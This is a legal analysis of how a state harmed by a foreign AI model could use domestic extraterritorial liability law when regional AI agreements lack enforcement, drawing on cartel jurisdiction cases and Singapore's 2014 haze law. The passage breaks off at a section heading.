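# Liability at home for AI harm caused from abroad: extraterritorial laws where regional AI agreements lack enforcement

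## Regional AI agreements and the liability law that would back them

Extraterritorial liability law is domestic law that makes someone pay for harm suffered at home but caused by conduct abroad. Governments have used it against foreign price-fixing cartels and companies that mishandle personal data, and Singapore passed such a law in 2014 after a regional agreement had failed to stop smoke from fires in neighbouring countries. AI raises a similar difficulty. Companies in a few countries build the most capable models, people nearly everywhere use them, and existing regional agreements on AI provide few means of compelling companies to act. A government whose residents are harmed may then look for a backstop, a measure meant to apply only where the regional agreement fails to secure compliance or compensation. Whether a domestic liability law could serve as that backstop depends partly on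 legal rights and partly on whether victims would receive any money.

In a hypothetical case, a company in state A trains a large language model and licenses it to other businesses. A second company, in state B, builds a medical-advice service on the model and sells subscriptions over the internet. The service gives several dozen subscribers in state C the wrong dose for a common blood-thinning drug, and they are hospitalized with internal bleeding. The company in A is the developer, the company that builds an AI model or system. The company in B is the deployer, the company or body that puts an AI system to use. Neither company has an office, staff or a bank account in C. B and C belong to the same regional AI agreement, but A does not.

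Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives a nearly identical example. A firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American company, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and the chatbot gives out false health information. Tran thinks the local firm's liability is relatively clear and the American company's is unsettled. If the patients are in a third country, as in the invented case, the deployer is foreign too, and its liability also becomes doubtful. Tran also mentions a real dispute on a smaller scale, in which an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts could hear it and whose law would apply.

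Liability here means a legal duty to pay the person who got hurt. Regulation mostly applies before harm occurs. It requires companies to test a model, keep records or warn users, and an authority checks that they do. A fine punishes a company for breaking such a rule, but the money goes to the treasury, so it doesn't help a patient in C with a hospital bill. Liability and regulation do overlap, since a broken safety rule can help a patient prove a claim, and the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to take care. Tran complains that scholars and lawmakers have focused mostly on preventing AI harm and have given comparatively little thought to who pays once it has happened.

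Tran uses a scheme from Louis Pauly in which the blood-thinner case is one of the easy ones, because the victims can be identified, their losses counted and a response made quickly. Insurers have begun to sell cover for some such harms. Tran still expects serious trouble when they cross a border, because countries differ on jurisdiction, on how much an injury is worth and in how well their courts work. The hardest cases in the scheme are catastrophes that no single state can remedy, and a domestic liability law can do little about those.

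### Three kinds of jurisdiction

International lawyers divide a state's authority over people and companies into three parts, and the kind of law C might pass needs all three.

Jurisdiction to legislate is a state's right under international law to apply its rules to particular conduct. C relies on this right if its parliament passes a law requiring anyone who supplies medical advice by AI, wherever they are, to compensate residents injured by that advice. The developer will object that it did all its work in A, under A's law, and never dealt with anyone in C.

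Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a court's power to hear a case against a given defendant. If the statute is in force and a patient sues both companies in C's capital, the judge must still decide whether the court has that power over a company with no presence in the country. The answer may differ for the two defendants, since the patient bought a subscription from the deployer but nothing from the developer.

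Jurisdiction to enforce is a state's power to compel compliance, which it may not exercise on another state's territory without consent. C's officials can seize a bank account in C, but they cannot seize one in A or take test records from the developer's offices there. International law gives states fairly wide freedom to legislate but strictly limits where they can enforce their laws, so a law of this kind can be much weaker in practice than its text suggests.

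Only B's officials can enforce payment in B, so a useful regional agreement would oblige B to make its companies pay foreign victims or to collect the judgments of C's courts. That would remove much of the difficulty with the deployer, but it would do nothing about the developer unless A joined too, since a treaty binds only the states that are party to it.

### What the regional agreements require

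The most developed of these agreements is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention's duties, set out in full in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), fall on states. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures on transparency, equality, privacy and risk assessment. Under Article 9, each party must also ensure that those responsible for an AI system answer for the damage it does to any of those three values. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024) lists civil liability among the means a party may choose, alongside criminal and administrative liability. B could therefore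 arguably satisfy Article 9 without giving the patients in C any claim to damages.

Article 14, on remedies, comes closer to what the patients need. Each party must make accessible and effective remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI systems, but only as far as its other international obligations already require a remedy, and only in a way consistent with its domestic legal system. The Council of Europe explains that parties are to apply their existing frameworks to AI. The patients would therefore get from B roughly what B's law already offered. Even for that, they would first have to show that a private company's bad dosing advice violated human rights, which is far from obvious.

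The more useful part of Article 14 requires each party to ensure that the relevant facts about any system that could significantly affect human rights are documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. These records would help a patient in court, but each party judges for itself which systems have a significant effect.

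The treaty is also looser about companies than about governments. A party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, the party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and file a declaration explaining how, which it may amend at any time. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the European Union. Read literally, that wording leaves out a European developer whose model injures people only in C.

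If B neglects its duties, the treaty provides no court that B must answer to and no penalty, and B can withdraw on a little over three months' notice. B must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also set up an independent domestic body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and the patients might be able to complain there. If C's government has a dispute with B, Article 29 directs the two states to negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose. The European Court of Human Rights can bind the Council's member states, but it hears claims against governments under a different treaty, so it could not order the deployer to pay.

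None of this is in force yet. The treaty had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. It would take effect at least three months after four more ratifications. If all four came before the end of December 2026, that date would be 1 April 2027. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have signed without ratifying, and a signature alone does not commit them to the duties above. China has not signed, nor has any country in Southeast Asia or Africa. A state that took no part in the drafting can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every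 existing party agrees to invite it.

Some of this vagueness is normal for a framework convention. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes such conventions as a two-step method in which states first accept underspecified obligations and later fill them in through protocols, which are supplementary treaties. A protocol on liability could follow, as the preamble expressly allows for further instruments. In the meantime, Article 22 lets each party grant wider protection than the treaty does, and C could cite it if another party complained that C's liability law was incompatible with the treaty.

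The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), by contrast, issued a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in 2024, followed in 2025 by an expanded guide on generative AI. The 2024 guide is for companies that design, develop or deploy AI in the region. It contains seven principles, including transparency, safety and accountability, and practical suggestions, such as matching the degree of human involvement in a decision to the probability and severity of harm. A service that recommends doses of blood thinners would plainly need a lot of human involvement. States do not ratify the guide, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule. Any legal force it has is likely to be indirect. For example, a court in C might treat it as evidence of what a careful deployer would have done.

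ASEAN states signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, according to Cepeda (2026) in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*. Cepeda described it as the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. It takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

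DEFA may contain little about harm from AI. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) placed AI under "cooperation on emerging topics", where the aim was a mechanism for regulators to work together on standards and rules as the technology changed. A duty to cooperate on standards does not oblige anyone to pay compensation. After the signing, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, listed the early projects as digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. The identities might help a patient's lawyer find out who runs the service. Gan also explained that countries which are ready may go ahead with particular initiatives while others join later. This suits a payments network but does not help C if B is among the countries that wait. Even if the AI provisions come under ASEAN's general procedure for economic disputes, only governments can bring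 a case there, and the last resort of a government that wins is to suspend trade concessions.

The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the Union's Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, is a plan for 2025 to 2030. It encourages member states to write national AI strategies, look for gaps in their laws and invest in data, computing and skills. Because it is a policy document, states do not ratify it, and it has no procedure for breach. A treaty with the same aims might be slow to take effect. The Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it took until 2023 for enough states to ratify it for it to take effect.

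The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a regional law with enforcement behind it. It binds companies directly, including some outside the Union. National authorities can demand documents and order a system off the market. Fines for practices the Act bans go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%. If a member state fails to apply the Act, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, whose authority no member can decline, and the court can order the state to pay a penalty.

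Yet a fine under the AI Act does not compensate a harmed patient, and the EU left compensation to other laws. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability, which never passed, and a revised Product Liability Directive, which did. Tran reads both as an admission that people harmed by AI systems face special difficulties of evidence and procedure. The one regional bloc that can compel companies over AI therefore had to deal with compensation separately. This suggests that stronger enforcement of the other agreements would not by itself close the gap for C, because they would also need a rule about who pays.

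### Why a claim against the other state rarely helps

Before it legislates, C's government might consider pursuing A or B itself. The no-harm rule in international law seems to fit, since it requires a state not to let activities on its territory cause significant harm in another state's territory.

The classic authority is the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. A metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. The farmers had poor prospects in court, because British Columbia's courts would not hear claims about damage to foreign land and Washington's had no jurisdiction over a Canadian company. The United States government therefore took up their case. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the start of 1932 and to let a tribunal decide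 the rest. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of "serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. It also set operating limits for the smelter.

The circumstances behind that precedent make it less encouraging for C. One company at a known site released a gas that scientists could trace into the territory of a friendly neighbour, and Canada consented to the tribunal. Even then, the final award came about fifteen years after the farmers began to complain.

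The rule also demands less than it first seems to. International courts treat it as a duty of due diligence, so a state that takes the care one could reasonably expect of it is not responsible for harm that happens anyway. When Argentina took Uruguay to the International Court of Justice over a pulp mill on their shared river, the Court held in 2010 that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and consult, but that Argentina had not proved a failure of care over the pollution itself. It awarded no money. The standard is even harder to define for AI. A could point to whatever safety rules it has, or argue that states have not yet agreed on what a careful government does about language models.

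It is also unclear whether the rule covers harm that travels as information, since it developed to deal with smoke and polluted water. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, limited its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm to activities that cause harm "through their physical consequences". Internal bleeding is a physical harm, but only text crossed the border into C. Governments have argued for years over a parallel question in cybersecurity, and several deny that due diligence is a binding duty there.

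Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, take a much bolder view of what states owe one another, or at least humanity. They argue that the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for inaction against grave harm, combines with the human right to life to oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Many international lawyers would resist the appeal to the precautionary principle because they dispute its legal status. Even if the whole argument is right, it only establishes a duty to regulate against extinction. A claim to compensation for a few dozen patients with internal bleeding would need a different basis.

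C would also need a court that could hear its claim, and no international court can hear a claim against a state that has not consented, either in advance or for the particular dispute. Argentina could sue Uruguay at the International Court of Justice only because the two had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a treaty about the river. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no such clause. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1985, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it generally. Most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries. C could still protest through diplomatic channels, but a small state may well hesitate to risk its good relations with a large one on behalf of a few dozen people.

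The International Law Commission saw the weakness of claims between states and in 2006 proposed civil liability as a way around it, in a set of principles on the allocation of loss from hazardous activities. Under these principles, each state should ensure that foreign victims of such activities on its territory get prompt and adequate compensation. To do this, it should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require insurance or other financial security where appropriate, and open its courts to foreign victims on the same terms as domestic victims.

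The principles would not help the patients in C, though. They are recommendations that the UN General Assembly commended to governments but has not turned into a treaty. They also depend on A and B to act, as the states where the activity takes place. And the Commission defined the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. In the blood-thinner case that sounds like the deployer, so the developer could well escape liability, even though it may be the only one of the two with enough money to pay. C has in mind using the same tool itself, as the state where the harm occurs.

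### The argument for a backstop

The case for such a law comes down to six premises.

1. C may legislate. International law allows it to apply its own liability rules to what the developer did in A and the deployer did in B.
2. C's court can hear the patients' case against each company.
3. The patients can prove that the AI system caused their injuries, along with whatever else the law requires about fault or defect.
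4. The patients can collect the money, either from something the companies own or are owed in C or with the help of courts abroad.
5. Other states' reactions are bearable for C. A and B may protest, retaliate or forbid their companies to comply, and C has to be able to live with the consequences.
6. The result improves on the agreement alone. With the law in place, companies take more care or victims recover more than they otherwise would, and the law does not do greater damage to cooperation in the region.

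The patients can force a company to pay only if all of the first four premises hold for that company, although a company that values its customers in C may settle or test its product better well before the last of these premises is challenged. A premise can also hold more strongly for one of the two defendants than for the other. For example, C's claim to jurisdiction may be stronger against the deployer, while the developer may be the one with the money.

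Tran would be sceptical of the whole approach because liability regimes confined to one territory are increasingly inadequate for harms that arise across many. A supporter of the backstop can concede much of this and still hold the sixth premise, which compares C's law with an agreement under which nobody is compensated, not with an ideal global system or an international compensation fund that does not exist. But the premise must also account for the agreement's own prospects. C's law could get every patient compensated and still fail the test if B responded by giving up on the agreement and its regulators stopped sharing what they knew about unsafe systems.

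## Harm at home as a ground for jurisdiction: cartel law

C first needs jurisdiction to legislate for work that the developer did in A and the deployer did in B. Courts have argued about this kind of jurisdiction mostly in cases on cartels, which are groups of competing companies that agree to fix prices or limit supply. A cartel can meet in one country and overcharge buyers in another, so the buyers' government must decide whether its law applies to the meeting.

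C would rely on the effects principle, the rule that a state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. An older and less controversial rule, objective territoriality, lets a state regulate an act that began abroad if part of it took place at home. If a man in A shoots someone across the border in C, the wounding happens in C, and hardly any government would deny C's right to prosecute. The effects principle goes further by covering conduct that took place entirely abroad and only had consequences, such as higher prices, at home. A state may also regulate its own nationals wherever they are, which gives A authority over the developer and B authority over the deployer, but gives C no authority over either.

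The two territorial rules overlap, and the American Society of International Law accepts in its guide for judges that effects can count either as part of territoriality or as a separate ground for jurisdiction. The blood-thinner case falls under both rules. Injury is an element of most personal-injury claims, and the patients bled in C, so C could present its statute as ordinary territorial legislation. That would be harder with a law on purely financial losses.

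### The *Lotus* judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law authorising it to prosecute a Frenchman for something he did on a French ship.

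The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey in 1927. The Court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory, but that international law leaves it "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its own laws at home to acts abroad. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* argues that no national law can bind anyone outside the national territory.

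C should not rely too heavily on the Court's broad statement. States later reversed the result for ship collisions by treaty, and many international lawyers now expect a state to show a real link to whatever it regulates. The Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary published by the American Law Institute in 2018, calls this a "genuine connection". The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its summary is not binding, but Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, expects it to have influence abroad. He also warns that some territorial links are too tenuous, and doubts, for example, whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank is enough. Harm is a stronger link, and section 409 of the Restatement, reproduced in the open casebook H2O, recognises a state's jurisdiction over "conduct that has a substantial effect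 within its territory".

The narrower part of the *Lotus* judgment is more useful to C. The Court noted that many countries treat an offence as committed at home if its effects occurred there, and it counted the Turkish ship as Turkish territory. It answered the argument that Demons had not intended any effect on that ship by observing that the law punishes manslaughter for its effects more than for the offender's intention. It found no international rule that required Turkey to take a different view. The same reasoning could apply to the developer, who presumably did not intend anyone to bleed.

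### The American cases

The effects principle took its modern form in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. Aluminium producers from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Canada had set up a Swiss company, the Alliance, to restrain production. Under a 1936 agreement, a member that produced more than its quota paid a royalty, and the members agreed to count exports to the United States towards the quotas. The American government sued the Canadian member under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. Judge Learned Hand considered it settled that a state may impose liability for "conduct outside its borders that has consequences within its borders". For liability under the Act, he required that the members intended to affect American imports and did affect them. He excluded foreign agreements with unintended effects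 in the United States, because almost any limit on supply in Europe or South America might have such effects.

The government could not show that the agreement had harmed imports. Imports had risen from about 15 million pounds a year to about 33 million but had fallen as a proportion of American production, and Hand refused to infer anything from either figure. He held that once the government had proved intent, the Canadian company had to prove that the agreement had no effect, and without that shift in the burden of proof the government would have lost.

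Many foreign lawyers did not regard Hand's rule as "settled law." Their governments protested against later American cartel suits, and several passed blocking statutes, which forbid compliance with another state's extraterritorial law or deny it legal effect. The Ninth Circuit's *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1977) was partly a response to these protests. An Oregon lumber business alleged that Bank of America and its associates had conspired to drive it out of Honduras. It said they had used old debts on a sawmill to obtain Honduran court orders, closed the mill with guards and troops, and had the manager falsely arrested.

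The court thought the effects test "incomplete because it fails to consider other nations' interests". It said a judge should first ask whether the conduct affected American foreign trade, or was meant to, and whether the effect was large enough to violate the Sherman Act. The judge should then consider comity, the restraint courts and legislators show out of respect for other states' interests. The court listed seven factors for this step, including any conflict with foreign law, the nationality of the parties, the foreseeability of the effect and how much of the conduct took place at home. Several of these would weigh against C, since both companies are foreign and did all their work abroad. Another factor, whether either state's enforcement is likely to secure compliance, favours large states over small ones.

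Judges can reach almost any result with the seven *Timberlane* factors. In *Hartford Fire*, nineteen American states alleged that London reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, had conspired to make pollution cover almost unavailable in the United States. The trial judge weighed the factors and dismissed the claims out of regard for English law, but the Ninth Circuit applied the same factors and revived the claims, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* post on the case recounts.

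The U.S. Supreme Court (1993) voted five to four to let the claims go ahead. It held that the Sherman Act reaches what companies do abroad if they intended a substantial effect in the United States and actually caused one. It saw no need to weigh the two countries' interests, because British law permitted the reinsurers' coordination but did not require it, so they could obey both countries' laws. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought Britain had a much stronger interest in regulating British companies. On the majority's reasoning, the developer could escape C's law only by showing that A's law required something that C's law prohibited. It would not be enough to show that A lets companies release models without medical testing.

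By then, Congress had put a version of the effects test into statute. Under a 1982 provision, which appears unchanged in the U.S. Code's *Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations* (2024), the Sherman Act covers conduct in foreign trade other than imports only if it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on trade inside the United States, on U.S. imports or on an American exporter. That effect must also give rise to a claim under the Act.

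That last requirement decided *Empagran* in 2004. A group of mostly European manufacturers had fixed the price of vitamins, and buyers around the world overpaid by $7 billion, according to the legal scholar Ralf Michaels, cited in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2022). Companies from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine had bought vitamins outside the United States but wanted to sue in U.S. courts because the cartel had also overcharged Americans. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover a claim based on foreign harm that is independent of the harm at home. It also rejected case-by-case balancing as "too complex to prove workable".

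C could easily accept that limit by compensating only injuries suffered in C. The decision also gives C a reason to legislate. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) sets out Michaels's point that the plaintiffs came from countries without effective remedies against cartels, so the refusal to apply American law left them with no remedy. If A's courts took the same view of AI harm, patients in C could not sue under A's law, and C would need a law of its own.

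### The European cases

The European Court of Justice at first asserted jurisdiction over foreign cartels without endorsing the effects principle. In *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio And Others v Commission Of The European Communities* (1988), known as *Wood Pulp*, the European Commission had found that producers based outside the European Community coordinated the prices they charged customers inside it. The Court held that jurisdiction depended on where the producers implemented their agreement. They had implemented it in the common market by selling there at the agreed prices, whether or not they used local subsidiaries or agents. Ryngaert notes that the Court also refused to consider comity, on the ground that this would call its jurisdiction into question. In 1993, however, the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings because similar prices did not by themselves prove collusion.

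*Wood Pulp* supports a law that covers the deployer, which sells subscriptions in C, but gives little support to one that covers the developer, which sells nothing there. In a later case, the American chipmaker Intel was in a position somewhat like the developer's. It had given rebates to Lenovo, a Chinese computer manufacturer. Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's judgment in Intel* (2017) explains that the chips were made and sold outside the European Economic Area, for use in computers built in China. According to a College of Europe presentation on the case, it is hard to call such indirect sales implementation in Europe.

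The Court relied instead on a "qualified effects" test, which Linklaters (2017) traces to an earlier merger case, *Gencor*. The EU has jurisdiction if it is foreseeable that the conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect there. Probable effects are enough, according to Bird & Bird's *CJEU mandates effects-based assessment of loyalty rebates under Article 102 TFEU*. The Court looked at Intel's strategy as a whole, so Intel could not avoid jurisdiction by arguing that the Lenovo deals, taken alone, had a negligible effect in Europe.

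A model inside a medical service is in some ways like a chip inside a laptop, so *Intel* is probably C's best precedent against the developer. But the Commission accused Intel of a deliberate campaign to shut out a rival that included the Lenovo deals. A developer that licenses its model to hundreds of businesses may have no plan connecting those licences beyond gaining customers.

### The American test and the blood-thinner case

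C would write its own statute and could word its test differently, but A and B would have more reason to object if C's law covered effects too remote even for American competition law. The American test does not apply to import trade, which the Sherman Act covers directly, and the deployer's sales to customers in C are much like imports. The test's wording therefore matters most for the developer, whose licence to a company in B is trade between two foreign countries.

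American courts disagree about what makes an effect *direct*. The Ninth Circuit held in 2004 that the effect must follow as an immediate consequence of the defendant's activity, while the Seventh Circuit required only a reasonably close causal link in 2012. The deployer's conduct probably had a direct effect under either standard, since its service stated a dose and the subscribers took it. Under the stricter standard, the developer could argue that its own effect was indirect because the deployer chose to use the model for medicine, wrote the model's instructions and perhaps connected it to a drug database. If the unmodified model gives the same wrong dose to anyone who asks, C can reply that the deployer merely passed the error on.

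C could reasonably treat even one case of internal bleeding as a *substantial* effect because the injury is serious for the patient, although several dozen patients are far fewer than the customers of a worldwide vitamin cartel. The cartel cases don't settle the point. They measure effects on a market, where each buyer may lose only a few cents and only the total is large. A statute limited to death and serious injury would be easier to defend than one that covered every wrong answer from a chatbot.

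Whether the injuries were *reasonably foreseeable* depends on what each company knew. The deployer took payments from subscribers in C, so it can hardly claim that it could not foresee injuries there. If it had told the developer about a medical service for the whole region, injury in C was foreseeable to the developer too. If the licence prohibited medical use, the developer could argue that it had tried to prevent such injuries, though a prohibition it never enforced should not count for much.

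The patients' injuries also *give rise to* their claims, because the effect in C is the loss they sue over. A subscriber with the same injury in a fourth country could not sue under C's law. Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, faced the same problem in an American court in 2001. It alleged that a cartel of heavy-lift barge operators had raised oil prices in the United States. The court accepted that this would be a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect, the Congressional Research Service reports, but Statoil's own losses came from what it had paid for barges in the North Sea.

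### Three harder cases

Suppose the developer instead publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A clinic in C downloads it and builds its own dosing tool, and the developer never learns that the clinic exists. C has full authority over the clinic, but its case against the developer is much weaker because the clinic made every decision after the download and paid the developer nothing. Some use in C was foreseeable, since popular models reach nearly every country, but the developer cannot see what users do with the model or recall the copies. C's claim would be stronger if the developer had recommended the model for medical use or had known about the dosing errors when it published. Otherwise, the presence of a file in C may be too weak a link to count as a genuine connection.

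An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, raises nearly the opposite problem. A company in B might send an agent to collect data online, and the agent might delete records on a hospital's network in C. The commands ran on machines in C, so C can rely on objective territoriality and hardly needs the effects principle. But the company may not have known that its agent would affect anything in C. If the law required the company to have foreseen which country would be affected, a company could strengthen its defence by monitoring its agents less closely. C would do better to ask whether the company could have foreseen that kind of damage to a network in any country.

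Election manipulation fits the test worst. A group abroad might use a foreign model to write thousands of false posts about a candidate in C. Voters have many reasons for their choices, so nobody could say with much confidence how many votes the posts changed. Even if the effect were proven, voters might have no claim, because they have no loss that a court can put a figure on. The candidate could perhaps sue for defamation. C has another ground for legislating. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* recognised jurisdiction over foreigners' conduct "directed against the security of the state" or a few other state interests. That ground might cover the group, but not a developer that directed nothing at C. Criminal penalties suit this harm better than compensation does.

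### Whether the principle has a limit

Critics have long complained that the effects principle has no natural limit. In *Beyond Balancing*, Gerber considered it incompatible with the premises of the traditional territorial view. Online services make the complaint more serious because a public chatbot can have users in well over a hundred countries. If each country may legislate because of effects at home, the developer must answer to all of them. The strictest country could then set the standard for everyone, including people in A who have no vote in that country.

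A foreseeability requirement solves part of this problem by protecting a small company whose app turns up in a country it had never considered. It does little for the largest developers, which can foresee use almost everywhere and can often see it in their own records. They did choose to offer a worldwide service, and they can block countries they don't want to serve, but blocking takes access away from people in those countries, and it doesn't work for published weights.

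The limit in *Empagran* resolves more of the objection. If each state compensates only injuries on its own territory, the developer does not pay twice for the same injury, however many states pass such laws. Its total liability depends on how much harm its model does. Standards still conflict, since one state may consider a model defective that another considers acceptable, and training a separate model for every country would be very expensive.

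Comity could ease that conflict, but international law may not require much of it. The Restatement (Third) treated weighing other states' interests as a legal duty. The Restatement (Fourth) dropped that position, finding too little state practice to support it. Ryngaert agrees about the practice but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and the prohibition on abuse of rights may still require a state to be reasonable. A and B would surely make the same argument.

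C's parliament should therefore write some restraint into the statute itself. It could, for instance, excuse a company whose home state had compelled the conduct. In the *Vitamin C* case, the Second Circuit dismissed price-fixing claims against Chinese companies because Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices, a decision that the Transnational Litigation Blog criticises. But a government that wanted to protect its AI companies could abuse this defence by ordering them to do what C's law forbids. C could guard against this by requiring the company to show that it faced severe penalties at home and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

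### Why cartels are the easier case

The United States, the EU and China all apply their competition laws to foreign conduct that affects their own markets. C can therefore cite the practice of the countries where most leading AI developers are based. But its position is weaker than the cartel cases suggest.

Mondaq's *The United States Supreme Court Limits the International Application* notes that most jurisdictions prohibit price-fixing, though their remedies differ. A foreign government may resent the triple damages available in American courts, but it will seldom defend the cartel itself. By contrast, A might well defend its developer. It may consider the model's release lawful and valuable, and see C's statute as an attack on its own AI policy.

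Cartel members also act deliberately and have to communicate their agreements to one another. The aluminium producers signed written agreements in 1931 and 1936 and set up a company to administer them. Nobody at the developer decided that the model should recommend the wrong dose. The error may have come from training data that no one examined, and any test records are in A. Competition authorities can also offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. Rhône-Poulenc, a French member of the vitamin cartel, cooperated with American prosecutors on those terms, and its Swiss competitor Roche agreed in 1999 to pay a $500 million fine. An employee of the developer might come forward, but the developer has no co-conspirator that could confess in exchange for leniency.

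Cartel members sell to the people they overcharge, so they usually have customers who owe them money in the country where the harm occurs, and often a subsidiary there as well. They are also reluctant to abandon a market as large as the United States or the EU. The deployer at least has subscribers in C, but the developer may have nothing there, and if C is a small country, losing its users would cost the developer very little.

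## Singapore's haze law

Singapore faced a problem much like C's, except that the harm came from smoke rather than software. Fires on farmland and in forests, most of them in Indonesia, have sent haze across the region since the 1980s. Companies and farmers burn vegetation to clear land cheaply, and drained peat can smoulder underground for weeks. In 2002, the ASEAN states signed an Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution, which took effect in November 2003. Its parties promise to prevent and monitor fires and to help one another put them out. A party that breaks its promise faces no penalty, and its neighbours can only consult or negotiate with it. Each state decides for itself whether to prosecute the companies on its territory. Indonesia's parliament approved the agreement only in September 2014, so for more than ten years it did not bind the country where most of the fires were. Chong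 and Schacherer (2025), in *Extra-territorial liability and enforcement*, attribute the agreement's limited effect to the lack of sanctions and to ASEAN's principle that members do not interfere in one another's affairs.

In June 2013, Singapore's air quality index reached 401, where any reading above 300 is hazardous. Parliament passed the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act on 5 August 2014, and it came into force on 25 September. Tan (2015), in *The ‘Haze’ Crisis in Southeast Asia*, called it "a dramatic piece of legislation". In his speech introducing the bill, the environment minister blamed companies that burn forests for short-term profit and said that people living near the fires suffered most (MSE, 2014). The Act gives those people no claim because it covers only harm in Singapore.

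### What the Act covers

Section 4 of the original text of the *Transboundary Haze Pollution Act 2014* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2014) extends the Act to any conduct abroad that causes or contributes to haze pollution in Singapore. To count as haze pollution, the smoke must come from a fire wholly outside Singapore, and the air quality index must stay at or above a set level for at least 24 hours. In practice, that level is the bottom of the "unhealthy" range. The Act applies the effects principle with a numerical threshold, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the effect in Singapore was substantial, as it would in a cartel case.

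Section 5 makes it a crime for a company to cause or contribute to the haze, or to condone someone else's doing so. Condoning includes failing to prevent conduct that the company had in mind or that was a reasonably foreseeable result of its own actions, and failing to stop such conduct once it has begun. The 2014 Act set a maximum fine of S$100,000 for each day of haze. A convicted company that had also ignored an official notice to act against the fire could be fined up to S$50,000 more per day. The total could not exceed S$2 million, which a company would reach after 20 days at the maximum basic rate.

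Section 6 is the part closest to the law C has in mind. It makes the same conduct a breach of duty and lets anyone in Singapore sue for the resulting injury, illness, property damage or economic loss, including lost profits. The loss must occur in Singapore, a limit much like the one in *Empagran*. The S$2 million cap on fines does not apply to damages. A claimant can sue whether or not the conduct is also a wrong in the country where it took place. Without that provision, Singapore's ordinary rule on foreign wrongs would generally require a claimant to show that the defendant was also liable under Indonesian law.

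The Act also makes a second company liable if it "participates in the management" of the company that holds the land. Under section 3, the second company must take an actual part in running the landholder, control its decisions about burning, or have the kind of control that a manager would have. Owning shares in the landholder or buying its palm oil is not enough by itself. The Act therefore covers a parent company that runs its plantations from Singapore, but probably not a passive investor.

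Section 7 contains the defences, which the defendant must prove on the balance of probabilities. A company escapes liability if a grave natural disaster or an act of war was the sole cause of the haze. It also escapes liability if someone else lit the fire without its knowledge or against its wishes. But it cannot blame its own employees, its agents, the contractors working on its land or their employees. It also cannot blame local people with customary rights to the land if it has an agreement with them about farming or forestry there. Parliament evidently expected companies to blame contractors or villagers. A company accused only of condoning a fire has a further defence if it took all reasonable measures to prevent the fire and then to stop or limit it.

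### One fire, step by step

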